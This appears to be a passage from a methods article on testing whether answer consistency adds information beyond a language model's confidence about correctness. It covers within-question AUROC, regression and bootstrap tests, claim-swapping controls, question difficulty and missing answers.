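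Even within one dataset, confidence may distinguish easy questions from hard ones without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example with two questions and ten responses to each in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a certainty of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten have a certainty of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 for the 20 responses together but 0.5 for each question separately.

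One study tested five reasoning models on competition maths and difficult science questions. One of its measures, the logit gap, is the difference in log probability between the most probable token and the twentieth, averaged over the response. When a right and a wrong response came from different questions, the right one had the larger gap 80.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% when both came from the same question. The AUROC for all responses together was 0.799, close to the different-question result, because about 99% of the pairs involved two different questions.

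Part of this difference comes from the choice of questions. Comparisons within a question require at least one right and one wrong response, which excludes the easiest and hardest questions. When Zhou and colleagues used the same questions for both kinds of comparison, the advantage of comparisons across questions shrank, and for the logit gap it was no longer clearly above zero. Zenn and Geiping found a similar weakness within questions. Among repeated responses to one prompt, correlations between probability and correctness centred on zero, except on MATH500.

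An evaluator should decide whether they need to compare different questions or different answers to the same question. Choosing which questions to send to a human expert requires the first comparison. Choosing between two answers to one question requires the second, and so a confidence measure that works within a question. Zhou and colleagues found that, within a question, scoring only the tokens of the final answer usually worked better than scoring the whole response, although the average AUROC was still only 0.633.

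### A procedure for testing incremental value

1. Choose the outcome and the sets of claims before looking at any results. The outcome might be whether a single claim is right or whether a whole biography is right. Every set should have the same number of claims.
2. Ask for each answer in a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to fit, just as Peter could repeat what he heard Helen say. If the claims come from one long text, ask about each of them again separately.
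3. Measure confidence in each claim in a separate conversation that contains only the question and that claim. If the prompt includes the rest of the biography, the confidence may already reflect how well the claims fit together. Use several measures, and take each one at least twice. Word the request identically for every claim, since choosing an answer can itself make a model more confident in it, according to research that Kumaran and colleagues cite.
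4. Measure consistency from a different set of outputs. Ask in several wordings so as to separate noise between wordings from persistent incoherence.
5. Divide the questions into two groups. Use one group to calibrate the confidence measures and fit the predictors. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, for example, treat 90% as 70%. Do this separately for each model and dataset.
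6. Use the other group to compare predictions with and without consistency, and report the differences in AUROC and in the log or Brier score.

Matching is the easiest comparison to explain. The evaluator pairs each consistent answer with an inconsistent one of nearly equal confidence, then compares how many are right in each group. The confidences have to be close because, among answers with confidences from 70% to 90%, the consistent ones might average 85% and the inconsistent ones 75%. That ten-point gap in confidence could make the consistent answers more accurate even if consistency itself indicated nothing. Close matching also discards answers without a partner, so the result may not apply to the most confident answers if nearly all of them are consistent.

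A regression can use every answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the evaluator fits:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + f(confidence) + b × consistency

The baseline predictor is the same equation without the last term. The function f should be a flexible curve, because if its shape is wrong, consistency could appear useful just by correcting the error. If there are several confidence measures, each gets its own curve.

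### How to tell whether a gain is real

A common mistake is to test the gain in AUROC with a standard test for comparing two AUROCs. That test was designed for separate predictors, but here one predictor contains the other. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated studies of 500 patients. When the new measure was useless, the test gave false positives less than 1% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. It was therefore also poor at detecting real effects. In one case, it detected a useful measure 10% of the time, compared with 60% for a likelihood-ratio test.

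The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed outcomes are under the regressions with and without the new measure. Vickers and colleagues recommend testing the new measure in the regression and using AUROC only to describe the size of the gain, on data not used to fit the predictors.

Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, found that the percentile bootstrap gave the most reliable interval for a change in AUROC. The method draws a sample of the same size from the data many times, with replacement, and recalculates the change each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

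With language models, the evaluator should draw whole questions and keep all the answers to each one together, as Zhou and colleagues did. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow. If 100 questions supply ten claims each, and errors within a question have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 claims provide only about as much information as 270 independent ones. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test also assumes independent answers, so with several claims per question the evaluator should check its result against the interval from drawing whole questions.

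A gain in AUROC can also be small because the starting AUROC is already high. Enserro and Miller note that even a useful new measure may barely change it in that case. Suppose consistency has an AUROC of 0.61 by itself and is independent of confidence among right answers and among wrong ones. If both scores are normally distributed with equal spread, adding consistency to confidence raises the AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.724, but from 0.95 only to about 0.952. On easy trivia questions, where stated confidence can reach an AUROC of 0.95, an evaluator would need very many errors to detect that gain.

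### Swapping claims between sets

A gain can pass all these checks and still not come from how the claims fit together. Some coherence measures rise with the individual strength of the claims, so they may capture strength that the confidence measures missed. An evaluator can test for this by swapping claims between sets.

To test the claim that the engineer grew up in Glasgow, the evaluator calculates how well the other claims in his biography support it. She then replaces those claims with equally confident claims from other people's biographies and recalculates the support. The swap keeps the confidence levels the same but breaks the relations between the claims.

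Roche's measure averages the probability of each claim given the other. Two related claims, each with probability 0.6, might score 0.83. Replacing one with an unrelated claim of the same probability lowers the score to 0.6. Two unrelated claims, each with probability 0.9, score 0.9, and replacing one with another unrelated claim of the same probability leaves the score unchanged.

The evaluator then repeats the regression with the scores from the swapped sets, averaged over many swaps. If these scores improve predictions as much as the original ones did, the improvement doesn't come from how the claims fit together.

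The replacement claims should keep their original subjects. If the evaluator changes a statement about a Lisbon bookbinder into one about the Glasgow engineer, she creates a new claim whose confidence she hasn't measured. The replacements should also be similar in length and topic to the claims they replace, because unrelated text can itself change a model's answers.

Kumaran and colleagues took similar precautions when they moved activations from one question to another. They matched the questions by length and included swaps between questions with similar confidence to measure the disruption that any swap causes. An evaluator swapping claims could likewise replace some claims with rewordings, which changes the text but preserves the relations among the claims.

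Sample agreement involves only one question, so there are no claims to swap. The evaluator can instead shuffle the agreement scores among answers with equal measured confidence, and check whether the real scores predict correctness better than nearly all the shuffled ones. This tests whether the remaining association is more than chance, but noise in the confidence measurements could still have caused it.

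### Difficulty, missing answers and the size of a set

Consistency may also add information to a confidence measure because it reflects how hard a question is. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. The table gives the average rank correlation between each of four signals and difficulty on two sets of competition maths problems.

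| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Inconsistency indicated difficulty much better than token entropy did. The relationship also held among problems the model had solved, with correlations of 0.550 and 0.423. An evaluator who controlled only for token entropy could therefore find that consistency adds information, even though an estimate of difficulty, or even the solution's length, would have added much of the same information.

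Whether to control for difficulty depends on the purpose. A user who wants to know which answers to trust can benefit from consistency even if it works by revealing which questions are hard. A researcher who wants to know whether agreement between claims is itself evidence should include difficulty in both predictors, estimating it, for example, by having other models answer the same questions.

Missing answers can change a consistency score considerably. In one example from Bao and colleagues, a model answered seven rewordings of a maths problem with E twice, A three times, and nothing usable twice. The seven responses make 21 pairs, of which four match, so consistency is 0.19. Leaving out the two missing answers would raise it to four pairs out of ten, or 0.40. Bao and colleagues count a missing answer as a mismatch so that a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. This treats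 declining to answer as inconsistency, so evaluators should also report how often each model declines and compare models at the same rate of answering.

An evaluator should also analyze sets of different sizes separately. If each pair of claims has an independent 2% chance of containing a contradiction, a set of three claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a set of ten has about a 60% chance. Larger sets are also less likely to be entirely correct, so mixing sizes would make consistency look informative even if it reflected only the number of claims.

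### Interpreting the result

The table shows what different results would mean, assuming that the evaluator has followed the procedure.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The gain for single claims persists as confidence measures improve, and disappears when the evaluator swaps claims | Relations between claims add information about each one |
| The gain shrinks towards zero as confidence measures improve | Consistency was compensating for poor measures of confidence |
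| The gain remains after the swap | The score reflects something else, such as strength, style or difficulty |
| There is a gain for whole sets but not for single claims | Errors occur together, but each claim is no more likely to be true |
| The interval is narrow and close to zero | Consistency adds little on this task |
| The interval is wide and includes zero | The test is too small to decide |

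For whole sets, the baseline should be the product of the calibrated confidences, which treats the claims as unrelated.

### What a user can infer without probabilities

Someone using a chatbot usually can't see token probabilities and has no reason to hold confidence fixed, so they can use agreement as a rough substitute for confidence. In the example of 1,000 answers, knowing only that an answer is consistent raises its chance of being right from 70% to 82%, and knowing only that it is inconsistent lowers the chance to 58%. This is true even though consistency adds no information once confidence is known.

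Treating confidence and consistency as independent evidence counts the same evidence twice. In this example, a consistent, high-confidence answer has a 90% chance of being right, but this mistake would give about 95%. For an inconsistent, low-confidence answer, the same mistake would give 37% instead of 50%.

Repeating the question in new conversations, with different wordings and with rival answers, can reveal instability that isn't visible in a single confident reply. Stated percentages are most useful for comparing answers from the same model, since a model that gives 88% for one answer may give a similar figure for every answer. To learn more about the engineer, the user would do better to look for the shipyard's apprenticeship register than to ask the model a tenth time.
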